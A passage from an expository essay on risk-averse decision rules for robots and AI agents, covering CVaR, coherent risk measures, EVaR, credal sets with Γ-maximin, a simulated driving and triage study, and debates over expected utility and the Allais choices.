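CVaR is also more sensitive than the mean to errors in the probabilities of rare failures. If the chance of losing the robot rises from 1 to 2 per cent and the chance of no failure falls by the same amount, the expected cost of crossing rises from 13.5 to 15.5, while CVaR at 0.1 rises from 45 to 64.5. A small α therefore makes the decision depend most on the figures the agent knows least about. Lowering α also doesn't account for a failure missing from the table, because CVaR uses the same list of outcomes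 as the mean.

### Axioms for a sensible risk measure

In 1999 Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed four axioms for measures of financial risk, and economists call a measure coherent if it satisfies all four. Majumdar and Pavone argue that risk measures for robots should satisfy these four and two more. They explain the axioms with an imaginary Robot Certification Agency, which makes each owner deposit enough money to cover the costs her robot might incur. The risk ρ(Z) is the size of the deposit. This interpretation requires costs to be expressed in money, which they assume at the start, although control engineers often use more abstract costs.

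| Axiom | Requirement | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If Z ≤ Z′ in every outcome, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′) | A larger deposit for a plan that is never costlier |
| Translation invariance | ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c | A toll of 5 that changes the deposit by anything other than 5 |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(bZ) = bρ(Z) for b ≥ 0 | A deposit that more than doubles when every cost doubles |
| Subadditivity | ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) | A surcharge for running two robots together |
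| Comonotone additivity | ρ(Z + Z′) = ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) if the two costs never move in opposite directions | A discount for a second robot that fails whenever the first does |
| Law invariance | Equal distributions have equal risk | A deposit that depends on which event causes a cost |

A risk measure that satisfies the first four axioms is called coherent. Together, positive homogeneity and subadditivity imply that the risk of a blend of two plans is never greater than the same weighted average of their separate risks, which makes optimisation easier. The expected cost, the worst case and CVaR at every level satisfy all six axioms.

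Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt whether two of the axioms, subadditivity and comonotone additivity, suit low-level control. A humanoid robot may have one cost for leaning and another for looking away from its target, but it cannot do one without the other, so comparing the joint risk with the separate risks means little.

They defend positive homogeneity by arguing that multiplying all costs by a constant only changes the unit. However, multiplying the costs can also mean that the stakes have grown. Suppose an owner can afford to lose one robot but would go bankrupt if she lost a hundred. For a hundred robots that will all sink together, she has reason to demand more than a hundred times the deposit for one. Under CVaR, the deposit is exactly a hundred times as large. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh describe a wider class, convex risk measures, which need not satisfy positive homogeneity but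 keep the preference for diversification.

Because CVaR is law-invariant, it adds no penalty for ignorance about what can fail once the agent has averaged its beliefs into one distribution. Expected utility adds none either. CVaR can express ambiguity aversion only if the agent keeps several distributions separate instead of averaging them.

### Where variance, value at risk and the worst case go wrong

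In many robotics papers, the objective to minimise is the mean cost plus a multiple of its variance. For the short route, with a multiple of 1, this comes to 13.5 + 437, or about 451. A robot using this rule would choose a guaranteed cost of 300 over a crossing whose worst possible cost is 210.

Majumdar and Pavone give a smaller example with four equally likely disturbances. One controller has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the other has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first controller's cost is lower in one case and equal in the other three, but the mean-plus-variance rule ranks it as worse, with a score of 3.75 against about 3.44, because raising the lowest cost from 1 to 2 reduces the variance by more than it raises the mean. The measure therefore violates monotonicity. It also fails positive homogeneity, subadditivity and comonotone additivity. Majumdar and Pavone list law invariance as the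 only property it satisfies in their comparison of measures, but it also satisfies translation invariance, since adding a constant raises the mean by that constant and leaves the variance unchanged.

VaR's fault is that it ignores how bad the outcomes beyond the threshold are. At level 0.05, the VaR of crossing is 15, so a robot that minimises VaR crosses, and it would still cross if losing the robot cost 200 million instead of 200. In Petrik and Ghavamzadeh's car-insurance example, a major accident has a probability of 0.5 per cent. When its cost rises from 10,000 to 1,000,000 dollars, VaR at 0.05 stays at 2,500, while CVaR rises from 3,250 to 102,250.

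VaR and CVaR can also rank the same options in opposite orders. The same owner can go uninsured or choose a deductible of 2,000 or 100 dollars. At level 0.25, the VaR of these options is 0, 112 and 322 dollars respectively, so going uninsured ranks best. Their CVaR is 950, 752 and 354 dollars, which puts the 100-dollar deductible first.

VaR can also penalise diversification. Suppose two robots cross independently, each with a 4 per cent chance of breaking down or being lost. Because this is below the 5 per cent limit, each has a VaR of 15 at level 0.05. The chance that at least one breaks down or is lost is 7.84 per cent, which is above the limit, so the VaR of their total cost is 60, twice the sum of their separate VaRs. The CVaR of their total cost is about 126, less than the sum of their separate CVaRs, which is 150.

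These faults matter for robots because a chance constraint, a familiar safety rule, is a limit on VaR. It caps the probability that some cost exceeds a threshold, for example the probability of a collision. Majumdar and Pavone consider such rules suitable for events that either happen or do not, but unsuitable where failures vary in severity. They also report that in 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

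The axioms exclude some bad risk measures but do not ensure that the rest are reasonable. The pure worst case satisfies every axiom, yet it ignores probabilities, so a worst-case agent treats a route with a 1 per cent chance of losing the robot the same as one with a 99 per cent chance. In Majumdar and Pavone's example, a self-driving car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage.

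### Entropic and distortion measures

The certainty equivalent under exponential utility, with its caution parameter λ, is itself a risk measure, called entropic risk, which control theorists have long used. It satisfies monotonicity, translation invariance and law invariance, but not positive homogeneity, as the robot example shows. At λ = 0.005, crossing has a certainty equivalent of 15.0 and the detour costs 16, so the robot crosses. If every cost doubles, the certainty equivalent of crossing becomes 35.7 and the detour costs 32, so the robot takes the detour. Entropic risk is incoherent because it lacks positive homogeneity. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh's tutorial wrongly attributes the incoherence to a failure of translation invariance, which is the same as the delta property that lets an exponential-utility agent ignore costs already incurred.

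An owner with limited savings may want this growing caution. The argument from units does not count against it either, because an owner who switches from dollars to cents can divide λ by 100 and make all the same choices.

Measures that satisfy all six axioms are called distortion risk measures, and each is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. The simplest mixture combines the mean, which is CVaR at level 1, with CVaR at one lower level. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh recommend this mixture because CVaR alone ignores everything outside the tail. At α = 0.1, for example, the CVaR of the short route is 45 whether the cost of an ordinary crossing is 10 or 0, so savings on 90 trips in 100 don't affect it. Half the mean plus half that CVaR is 29.25, and a weight of just 8 per cent on CVaR is enough to make the robot take the detour.

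| Measure | Short route | Axioms it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 13.5 | none |
| CVaR at 0.1 | 45 | none |
| Half mean, half CVaR at 0.1 | 29.25 | none |
| Worst case | 210 | none |
| VaR at 0.05 | 15 | subadditivity |
| Mean plus semideviation | 34.1 | comonotone additivity |
| Entropic risk, λ = 0.01 | 17.9 | positive homogeneity, subadditivity, comonotone additivity |
| Mean plus variance | 451 | monotonicity, positive homogeneity, subadditivity, comonotone additivity |

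The semideviation in the table is the square root of the average squared overshoot of the mean. Unlike the variance, it does not penalise unusually low costs, and the measure is coherent.

Choosing a distortion risk measure still requires a judgement about how much weight to give the tail. Majumdar and Pavone suggest that a robot could learn the weights from how people assess risk in the same task. Users would then find the robot's level of caution familiar, though people may assess risk poorly. Every coherent risk measure can also be written as the highest expected cost over a set of probability distributions. For conditional value at risk, the level determines the size of this set, so it can also express how uncertain the probabilities are.

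### How far CVaR agrees with expected utility

For a fixed t, the expression t + E[(Z − t)⁺]/α is the expected value of a disutility function that is flat for costs up to t and rises by 1/α for each unit of cost above t. If a plan and a value of t jointly minimise the expression, the plan also minimises expected disutility with t fixed at that value, because any plan with a lower expected disutility at the same t would lower the joint minimum.

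At α = 0.3 the two routes compare as follows.

| Threshold t | Short route | Detour | Lower expected disutility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.7 | 30 | short route |
| 16 | 25.9 | 16 | detour |

The lowest of the four figures is 16, so the agent takes the detour and t is 16. At that threshold, a delay counts as no worse than an ordinary crossing, while each unit of cost above 16 counts as 3⅓ units. If t is fixed at 10 instead, the ranking reverses because all the possible costs lie at or above the bend. The disutility is a straight line there, so the agent behaves as if it were risk-neutral.

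The right threshold t depends on the options available. If the detour cost 25, the agent would cross, at a CVaR of 21.7, and the right t would be 10. Changing the cost of one route therefore changes the disutility function that is supposed to apply to both. Only the expected-utility description of the choice changes in this way. A route's CVaR does not depend on the other routes, so adding a third route never changes the order of the first two.

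Street (2009), in *On the Conditional Value-at-Risk Probability-dependent Utility Function*, accordingly treats CVaR as a utility function that depends on the probabilities of the option being assessed, which ordinary expected utility does not allow. Exponential utility avoids this problem. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh show that replacing the bent line in the CVaR formula with an exponential yields entropic risk. Changing t then multiplies every option's expected exponential by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

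No single disutility function can reproduce all the choices of an agent that minimises CVaR at 0.3. Suppose the robot must commit to a route in advance, and there is a 70 per cent chance that the customer will cancel, at zero cost. The worst 30 per cent of outcomes are then the trips that go ahead, so CVaR equals the average cost of those trips, which is 13.5 for crossing and 16 for the detour. The agent therefore commits to crossing, although it would take the detour if the trip were certain. Under expected utility, the chance of cancellation adds the same amount to both options, so it cannot affect the choice. CVaR violates the independence axiom, which requires that a possibility common to both options not affect the choice between them.

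The link to expected utility is still useful for computation, because a planner can fix t, solve an ordinary expected-disutility problem, and then search for the best t. It also means that for any single CVaR-optimal choice, some expected-utility maximiser with a convex disutility would make the same choice from the same menu.

It does not show that the robot's owner has this disutility, or that the arguments for maximising expected utility support minimising CVaR. An owner who has a budget of 16 and must borrow at a high rate beyond that may have a disutility that bends at 16. But her budget sets this threshold, so it stays at 16 when the price of the detour changes.

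## How a risk measure stands in for a prior that cannot be written down

CVaR has a second interpretation, in which the agent cares only about expected cost but distrusts its nominal model. For each route, it calculates the expected cost under the worst-case probabilities it considers possible, then picks the route where this cost is lowest. An agent with no prior over failures can follow this rule, because the rule requires only a limit on how wrong the nominal model might be.

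### The worst distribution in a set

Every coherent risk measure has the form

ρ(Z) = max { E_m[Z] : m ∈ M },

where M is a set of probability distributions over the outcomes and E_m[Z] is the expected cost under the distribution m. This is the measure's dual representation. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, demonstrated that methods based on scenarios of this sort are a universal way of producing coherent measures. Majumdar and Pavone call the set M the risk envelope.

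Any such maximum is coherent, which is easy to check. A toll of 5 raises the expected cost by 5 under every distribution in M, so it also raises the maximum by 5. The maximum is also subadditive. The joint risk of two robots uses one distribution for both, while separate assessments can use a different worst distribution for each, so the joint risk cannot exceed the sum of their separate risks. The converse, that every coherent measure is such a maximum for some set M, requires a theorem.

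For CVaR, M contains every distribution formed by multiplying each nominal probability by some factor between 0 and 1/α, provided that the results still add up to 1 (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*). The worst of these distributions multiplies the probability of the worst outcome by the full 1/α, then does the same for the next worst, and so on until the total reaches 1. The remaining outcomes get a probability of zero.

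This procedure gives the same answer as the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. For any m in the set and any threshold t,

E_m[Z] ≤ t + E_m[(Z − t)⁺] ≤ t + E[(Z − t)⁺]/α.

The first step holds because Z is at most t plus its excess over t, and the second because m is at most 1/α times the nominal probability. Both steps hold for every t, so the expected cost under m is at most the minimum of the right-hand side over t, which is CVaR. The expected cost equals CVaR when m gives each outcome the most probability allowed, starting with the costliest, until the total reaches one.

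### The level as a factor of doubt

For the robot's short route, the worst distributions are as follows.

| α | Largest factor (1/α) | No failure | Delay | Breakdown | Loss | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 6% | 3% | 1% | 13.5 |
| 0.58 | 1.71 | 82.9% | 10.3% | 5.1% | 1.7% | 16 |
| 0.30 | 3.33 | 66.7% | 20% | 10% | 3.3% | 21.7 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 0% | 60% | 30% | 10% | 45 |
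| 0.05 | 20 | 0% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 75 |

The expected costs are the CVaR figures from the previous section. At the break-even level of 0.58, the agent multiplies each failure probability by about 1.71. An owner who suspects that her designers underestimated every failure probability by more than that factor should send the robot by the detour, even if she is otherwise risk-neutral. If she suspects that they underestimated only the probability of loss, the routes tie at a factor of 2.25.

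*Simulation of Coherent Risk Measures Based on Generalized Scenarios* points out that the quantity of interest is the value of the maximum, not the distribution that attains it, but a designer can still learn something from that distribution. At α = 0.05, it gives ordinary crossings zero probability and the loss of the robot a probability of one in five. Few designers would defend those figures as a possible description of the ground. A designer who could not defend them would have to justify her choice of α by her dislike of bad outcomes instead of her doubts about the model.

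In a run with many steps, the factor 1/α is a budget for the whole run. Chow and colleagues proved that the CVaR of the total cost equals the highest expected cost that an opponent can cause by multiplying transition probabilities, if the product of the factors along every possible run is at most 1/α. With α = 0.1, an opponent who makes one mishap five times as likely can make a later one in the same run at most twice as likely. In an example from Rigter, the opponent raises the probability of a bad first transition from 0.1 to 1, which uses the whole budget at once. Because the budget limits a product of factors, one tenfold error counts as much as a fivefold error followed by a twofold one. Chow and colleagues' description of the budget as limiting the "number of things that can go wrong" is therefore imprecise.

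### What a bound on error leaves out

The dual representation shows that a route's CVaR is an upper bound on its true expected cost whenever the true probabilities lie in the set. To obtain this guarantee, the owner has to supply a nominal model and a bound on its error, but she does not have to say which of the alternatives are more likely.

Leaving out the weights can change the decision. The designer in the earlier example gave odds of four to one that the chance of loss was 1 per cent rather than 10 per cent, which put the expected cost of crossing at 17.1. If her odds had been 99 to one, the expected cost would have been 13.7 and the robot would have crossed. An agent that only lists the two values as possible gets a worst-case cost of 31.5 in both cases and always takes the detour. Evidence against the 10 per cent figure changes its decision only if it rules that figure out.

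The set of distributions behind CVaR is also rigid, because it allows the same factor of error for every outcome, however much is known about each one. Suppose the owner trusts her figures for delays and breakdowns but knows only that the chance of loss is between 0.5 and 4 per cent. Her worst case is a 4 per cent chance of loss, which gives an expected cost of 19.5. To cover a fourfold error with CVaR, she would need α = 0.25, which also quadruples the chances of delay and breakdown and raises the expected cost to 24. If the detour cost 22, the robot would cross when planning for her worst case but take the detour when minimising CVaR.

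CVaR is just as rigid with probabilities that nobody doubts. If a fair lottery with one losing ticket in a hundred decided the robot's fate, CVaR at 0.58 would still count the chance of losing as 1.7 per cent. This is because CVaR is law-invariant, meaning that it depends only on the distribution of costs. A coherent measure whose set of probability distributions is tailored to the owner's knowledge can increase the doubtful probabilities and leave the lottery's unchanged. Such a measure is not law-invariant, and it can express ambiguity aversion.

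### Entropic value at risk

Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced another coherent measure, entropic value at risk (EVaR), in 2011. Its set contains every distribution m whose relative entropy from the nominal distribution p is at most ln(1/α):

D(m‖p) = Σ m(i) · ln[m(i)/p(i)] ≤ ln(1/α).

Relative entropy is the average, under m, of the logarithm of the factor by which m changes each nominal probability. CVaR caps each factor at 1/α, whereas EVaR caps only the average logarithm, at ln(1/α). EVaR therefore allows a very large factor on an outcome that remains fairly rare under m. If no factor exceeds 1/α, the average logarithm cannot exceed ln(1/α), so every distribution in the CVaR set is also in the EVaR set, and EVaR is never below CVaR at the same level.

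The robot becomes indifferent between its two routes at a level of 0.58 for CVaR and about 0.995 for EVaR.

| Outcome | Nominal probability | Worst case for CVaR at the tie | Worst case for EVaR at the tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | 90% | 82.9% | 88.4% |
| Delay | 6% | 10.3% | 6.0% |
| Breakdown | 3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| Loss | 1% | 1.7% | 2.2% |

EVaR more than doubles the probability of losing the robot and barely changes the probability of a delay. At α = 0.1, it multiplies the probability of loss by about 64 and gives a crossing cost of 139, compared with 45 under CVaR. An owner who switched between the two measures without changing α would drastically change how cautious she is.

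EVaR is the minimum of CE(λ) + ln(1/α)/λ over all positive λ, where CE(λ) is the certainty equivalent under exponential utility. The certainty equivalents of independent costs add up, so EVaR can be much easier to compute for a sum of many such costs than CVaR, which requires the distribution of the total. Entropic risk, which is CE(λ) itself, replaces the fixed limit on how far the opponent can move from the nominal model p with a penalty. It is the highest value of E_m[Z] − D(m‖p)/λ over all distributions m, so the opponent may choose any distribution, but the penalty grows with its distance from p.

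### Zero times any factor is zero

Reweighting the nominal model cannot add a failure that the model leaves out. If a failure's nominal probability is zero, multiplying it by 1/α gives zero at every α. EVaR has the same limit, because the relative entropy is infinite whenever m gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under p. Even as α approaches zero, the CVaR of the short route rises only to 210, the worst cost on the designers' list, and the calculation never includes the motor fire that nobody thought of.

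CVaR helps almost as little when the model includes a failure but gives it far too small a probability. Suppose the designers add the fire with a probability of one in a million and a total cost of about 20,000. At α = 0.1, this raises CVaR by 0.2. If the true probability is one in a thousand, the fire adds 20 to the expected cost. CVaR at this level can increase the weight on an outcome at most tenfold, which is too little to correct a probability that is a thousand times too small.

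A model can also assign zero probability to a failure that its designers did imagine. Designers often estimate probabilities from data by maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the observations most probable. For a failure that has not yet occurred, that value is zero. A robot can easily complete its first 100 crossings without a loss even if each crossing has a 1 per cent chance of loss. If its designers then use the observed frequencies as their nominal model, CVaR treats the loss of the robot as impossible when they have the least evidence about it.

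### Credal sets and the Γ-maximin rule

One remedy is to build the set from the evidence rather than from multiples of a single estimate. A credal set is the set of distributions an agent considers plausible, with no weights on them. The idea comes from Isaac Levi and Peter Walley's work on imprecise probability. The mathematics is close to that of risk measures, and *Williams Coherence and Beyond (2015)* lists coherent risk measures among the special cases of Walley's consistency condition for imprecise probabilities.

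The best-known rule for acting on a credal set is Γ-maximin. When outcomes are costs, the agent finds each option's highest expected cost over the set and chooses the option with the lowest. The name comes from the version for utilities, in which the agent maximises the minimum expected utility. The highest expected cost has the same formula as the dual representation, except that the set now represents what the agent knows. Foellmer and Weber, in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures*, stress the strong connection between risk measures and the economic theory of preferences under uncertainty, where Γ-maximin has its own axioms.

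If the chance of losing the robot lies between 0 and 3 per cent and the other figures are reliable, the expected cost of crossing lies between 11.5 and 17.5. The highest value exceeds 16, so under Γ-maximin the robot takes the detour. An interval like this one is what about 100 crossings without a loss would leave. A standard 95 per cent upper bound is the value of q at which n crossings would all be safe with a probability of only 5 per cent:

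(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The bound falls below 2.25 per cent, the loss probability at which the routes are equally good, after 132 crossings without a loss, and from then on the robot crosses. If one robot is lost along the way, this takes about 209 crossings. A risk-neutral owner should use a route with a true loss probability of 1 per cent, but the chance of completing 132 crossings of it without a loss is only 27 per cent. The test keeps dangerous routes closed but will usually delay the opening of acceptable ones too.

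A robot that applies Γ-maximin one trip at a time will not gather this evidence itself, because it takes the detour as long as the upper bound is too high, and taking the detour does not lower the bound. The crossings have to come from test drives, other robots or a decision rule that counts the value of information.

### Separate settings for bad luck and for doubt

Γ-maximin hedges against ignorance of the probabilities but is risk-neutral once they are known, while CVaR with a single estimate does the opposite. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, published in October 2026, combine the two. They select the plan that minimises

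minₜ { t + max over m ∈ M of E_m[(Z − t)⁺] / α },

which is the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula with the worst model in a credal set M in place of the nominal one. The level α governs the outcome tail, as before. A separate parameter governs the size of M. (Löhr and colleagues write τ for the level and α for the other parameter, which is β here to avoid a clash.)

M contains every model whose relative likelihood is at least β. A model's relative likelihood is the probability it assigns to the observed data, divided by the probability the best-fitting model assigns to the same data. With β = 1, only the best-fitting model qualifies, and as β approaches 0, every model does. If a robot has completed n crossings without a loss, M contains every loss probability up to 1 − β^(1/n), which is the bound from the previous example with β in place of 0.05.

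This set avoids the problem of the zeros. M consists of all distributions m with D(p̂‖m) ≤ ln(1/β)/n, where p̂ is the distribution of observed frequencies and n is the number of observations. EVaR uses relative entropy in the other direction, D(m‖p), which is infinite when m gives positive probability to an outcome that has probability zero under p. D(p̂‖m) can stay finite when m gives positive probability to an outcome that was never observed, so M can include distributions in which a failure that has never occurred is possible. The radius also shrinks as n grows, whereas the factor 1/α in CVaR does not depend on n.

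However, the failure must still be on the list. A credal set over delay, breakdown and loss contains no distribution that assigns probability to a motor fire. The designers could add a category for unlisted failures and bound its probability from test data, but they would also have to guess its cost, and the worst-case figure would depend heavily on that guess.

Several older rules are special cases of the combined one.

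| α | β | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Lowest expected cost under the best estimate |
| Below 1 | 1 | Lowest CVaR under the best estimate |
| 1 | Below 1 | Γ-maximin |
| Close to 0 | Below 1 | Best worst outcome among those that the credal set allows |
| Any | Close to 0 | Best worst outcome among all those listed |

The two forms of caution reinforce each other. Suppose the robot's nominal chance of loss is 1 per cent, but the data are consistent with a chance of up to 2 per cent. The cost of crossing is 15.5 under Γ-maximin and 15.0 under CVaR at level 0.7 with the nominal model, so the robot would cross under either rule alone. The combined rule applies CVaR at level 0.7 with a 2 per cent chance of loss, which raises the cost to 17.9, and the robot takes the detour.

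### The driving task

Löhr and colleagues tested the combination on a problem much like the robot's. A simulated car must reach a target on a grid with 64 free cells. Each step subtracts 1 from the total reward, arrival adds 40, and a crash subtracts 8 and ends the drive. The direct route takes 8 steps and passes through three hazard cells, each of which causes a crash with probability 0.1. The chance of a crash on this route is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent, and the average total reward is 20.4. A safe detour takes 26 steps and always yields 14, so a risk-neutral driver who knew the probabilities would take the direct route.

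The car plans from a fixed set of data and cannot explore. The data contain 1,000 safe observations of every ordinary cell but only k observations of each hazard cell, where k ranges from 1 to 50. Löhr and colleagues compared three agents. The first maximises the expected gain under the best estimate of each cell's crash probability. The second minimises CVaR at level 0.1 under the same estimates. The third uses the combined rule, with the same CVaR level and β = 0.15. They drew 150 sets of data, had each agent plan a route from each set, and drove each route 1,000 times. They repeated this on a map with 8,126 free cells, where the shortcut crosses a belt of hazard cells. Each hazard cell has a crash probability of 1.2 per cent, and the total chance of a crash on the shortcut is about 13.5 per cent.

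| Agent | Small map, k from 1 to 50 | Large map, k from 1 to 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain, best estimate | Crashes in about 27% of drives | Crashes in about 13% of drives at every k |
| CVaR, best estimate | Takes the shortcut while the hazard is under-observed | Takes the shortcut up to k = 67, crosses the hazard in 73% of data sets at k = 90, safe from k = 167 |
| CVaR, credal set | No crashes at any k | No crashes at any k |

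The CVaR agent without a credal set fails because it estimates the crash probability as zero until the data contain a crash, so its estimated loss distribution has no tail to avoid. A given path through three hazard cells has no recorded crash with probability 0.9^(3k), which is 73 per cent at k = 1, 28 per cent at k = 4 and 8 per cent at k = 8. On the large map, where crashes are rarer, paths tend to go much longer without one. The agent with the credal set instead allows a crash probability per cell of up to 0.85 after one safe observation, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty. Both agents minimise CVaR at the same level, so the credal set accounts for the difference between them.

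The expected-gain agent's mean gain over all values of k was 19.1, slightly below the true average of the direct route. When it had little data, it avoided cells where a crash had happened by chance, which sometimes led it onto a longer path through a fourth hazard cell. In effect, it chose the path whose recorded outcomes were the luckiest, much as the optimizer's curse predicts.

The design favours the credal agent partly because the detour is already very well explored. Even with 1,000 observations of each of the detour's 25 intermediate cells, the small remaining doubt about them adds up to a worst-case crash probability of 4.6 per cent. With 100 observations per cell, the same calculation gives 38 per cent, and the detour would no longer look safe. Löhr and colleagues note that the agent prefers the detour only if the data cover those cells often enough.

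The hazard is also real in every trial, and bad enough that a CVaR agent with perfect knowledge would avoid it too, so extra caution never leads to a wrong choice by the agent's own standard. If the hazard cells had been harmless, the direct route would have gained 32 per drive and the detour 14. But even after 50 safe observations of each hazard cell, the agent would have kept taking the detour, because the worst-case chance of a crash on the direct route would still have been above 10 per cent, enough to fill the whole tail at level 0.1.

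In a simulated hospital triage, a program sends each patient home, treats them for flu or admits them to intensive care. Sending home a patient with sepsis incurs a loss of 20, and admitting a healthy one a loss of 8. The training data contain only about 6 of the 120 septic patients with one unusual set of symptoms. Compared with a risk-neutral program, the combined rule lowered the CVaR of the loss from 10.2 to 6.7 but raised the mean from 1.63 to 1.97. Applying the same rule to the best estimate alone, or to credal sets from an ensemble of networks, also reduced the tail loss but roughly tripled the mean, because the program admitted nearly everyone. With 30 of the unusual cases in the training data, the combined rule no longer had an advantage over the ensemble's credal sets.

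How well the method works therefore depends on whether the set is wide in the right places. Löhr and colleagues count the training examples that resemble the new case and widen the set when there are few. To judge resemblance, they compare the recorded measurements directly for the simulated patients and a neural network's learned features for images. They acknowledge that the method relies on the quality of those features and that they have no formal guarantee for the sets.

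### Who chooses the level and the set

The choice of β shows how much judgement remains after the data have been collected. If no robot is lost, the upper bound on the chance of loss falls below 2.25 per cent after the following numbers of crossings.

| Rule for the upper bound | Crossings without a loss before the robot crosses |
|---|---|
| Relative likelihood, β = 0.15 | 84 |
| 90 per cent confidence | 102 |
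| 95 per cent confidence | 132 |
| 99 per cent confidence | 203 |

The data give no reason to prefer one row to another. A Bayesian who starts with every loss probability between 0 and 1 equally likely has a mean estimate of 1/(n + 2) after n safe crossings. If she is risk-neutral, she sends the robot across after 43 safe crossings. Her prior is also a choice, and a different one would give a different number. In medical images, Löhr and colleagues found that very small values of β led to nearly uniform predictions, which did well on CVaR but badly on average. Setting β = 1 gave the best average on clean data, but losses rose as the images became more distorted. A designer who did not know how distorted the images would be could not have used these results to choose the right β.

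Different people may be entitled to set the two parameters. The owner can decide how much she minds a bad outcome, at least while she bears the consequences. How wrong the model might be is a technical question that engineers can judge from the record of earlier models. If the true failure rates on past routes were rarely more than three times the predicted ones, a factor of 3 is a reasonable allowance for a similar route. CVaR on its own combines risk aversion and doubt about the model in one number, so α = 0.33 could reflect a cautious owner or a poor model. Majumdar and Pavone imagine regulators one day prescribing risk measures for autonomous cars and drones. A regulator would have good reason to ask for the two settings separately, because only the allowance for model error should shrink as evidence grows.

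Choosing a credal set, like choosing a prior, requires someone to decide which possibilities to take seriously, and the agent's choice may depend on what they include. But a credal set commits the agent to less than a prior does, and the two can lead to different choices. Suppose the probability that the ground is soft lies somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. A wheeled robot costs 10 on firm ground and 20 on soft, a tracked robot costs 20 on firm ground and 10 on soft, and the detour costs 16 either way. Each robot has a worst-case expected cost of 18, so Γ-maximin selects the detour. No single probability of soft ground could justify the detour, because at any probability at least one of the robots has an expected cost of 15 or less.

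The disagreement disappears if the owner may toss a coin to choose the vehicle. The coin toss has an expected cost of 15 on any ground, so Γ-maximin selects it, and a Bayesian who gives soft ground a probability of 0.5 might do the same. When such mixtures are available and the set of distributions is closed and convex, the option that Γ-maximin selects is also optimal for some distribution in the set, called the least favourable one. That distribution depends on the options. If the tracked robot is out of service, the owner should take the detour, which would be justified by a probability of soft ground between 0.6 and 0.8. A prior would not change when a vehicle became unavailable, because that is no evidence about the ground.

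## Whether it is rational to be more cautious than expected utility requires

An agent can be more cautious than expected utility requires in two ways. It can give bad outcomes more weight than their known probabilities, as conditional value at risk does, or it can consider several sets of probabilities and plan for the worst, as Γ-maximin does. Either rule can lead to choices that, taken together, no single utility function and prior would produce. Defenders of expected utility regard such choices as mistakes, while critics think the theory's axioms are too demanding.

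### The independence axiom and the sure-thing principle

The main argument for expected utility rests on the independence axiom, which concerns gambles with known probabilities. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, explain it with a coin. Before the toss, the agent chooses between gambles P and Q. It faces the gamble it chose if the coin lands heads, and gamble R, whatever it chose, if the coin lands tails. The axiom requires the agent to choose P exactly when it would choose P over Q without the coin. Savage's sure-thing principle requires the same when an event without a given probability, such as rain, replaces the coin.

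1. If two plans have the same result in some event, that result gives no reason to prefer either plan.
2. An agent should therefore rank the plans by their results in the remaining cases, whatever the shared result is.
3. An agent that does so, and also meets less disputed conditions such as ranking all its options consistently, ranks them by expected utility.
4. Therefore, an agent that departs from expected utility out of caution violates a requirement of rationality.

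CVaR fails this test, as the example of the customer who might cancel showed.

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, mention a second common defence of maximising expected utility, that agents who do it fare better in the long run. This defence is weaker for a robot that might be lost on its third trip, because its gains and losses may not have time to average out.

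### Aversion to risk in utility itself

Another objection is that caution beyond expected utility makes no sense, because utility already includes it.

1. Decision theorists infer an agent's utilities from its choices among gambles, and pick the numbers so that the gambles it prefers have higher expected utility.
2. Any dislike of risk in those choices is therefore already part of the numbers.
3. Therefore, an agent cannot also be averse to risk in utility. If it seems to be, someone has measured its utilities wrongly.

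A reader of kilobug's forum post objected that if an agent does not pick the option with higher expected utility, "it's not actually utility".

Clatterbuck and colleagues offer an example in favor of being more cautious than expected utility requires. One coin toss wins 10 or loses 1, and another wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected value of 4.5, but the second seems far worse, even if the payoffs are in units of utility. A defender of expected utility can reply that readers are picturing money. If the payoffs are in utility, an even chance of losing 1,000,001 units is by definition exactly offset by an even chance of gaining 1,000,001 units.

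The objection works against an agent whose choices satisfy the expected utility axioms, but other agents may have no utilities that fit their choices. The objection therefore cannot show that an agent ought to satisfy the independence axiom, which has to be defended separately.

### The Allais choices and risk-weighted expected utility

The economist Maurice Allais described choices of this kind in 1953. People choose first between bets A and B, then between C and D. The last two columns of the table assume that 5 million dollars has twice the utility of 1 million, and that getting nothing has a utility of zero.

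| Bet | Chance of nothing | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million | Expected utility | Risk-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1% | 89% | 10% | 1.09 | 0.990 |
| C | 89% | 11% | 0% | 0.11 | 0.012 |
| D | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.020 |

Clatterbuck and colleagues report that most people prefer A to B and D to C. Switching from A to B exchanges an 11 per cent chance of 1 million dollars for a 10 per cent chance of 5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, and so does switching from C to D. Both switches therefore change expected utility by the same amount, whatever utilities a person gives to the three prizes, so these preferences are inconsistent with maximising expected utility.

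The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility permits both common preferences. It adds a function r to represent the agent's attitude to risk. To value a bet, the agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome. For each step up to a better outcome, it adds the gain in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. The table uses r(p) = p², so bet B is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1, or about 0.990, which is slightly less than the certain million.

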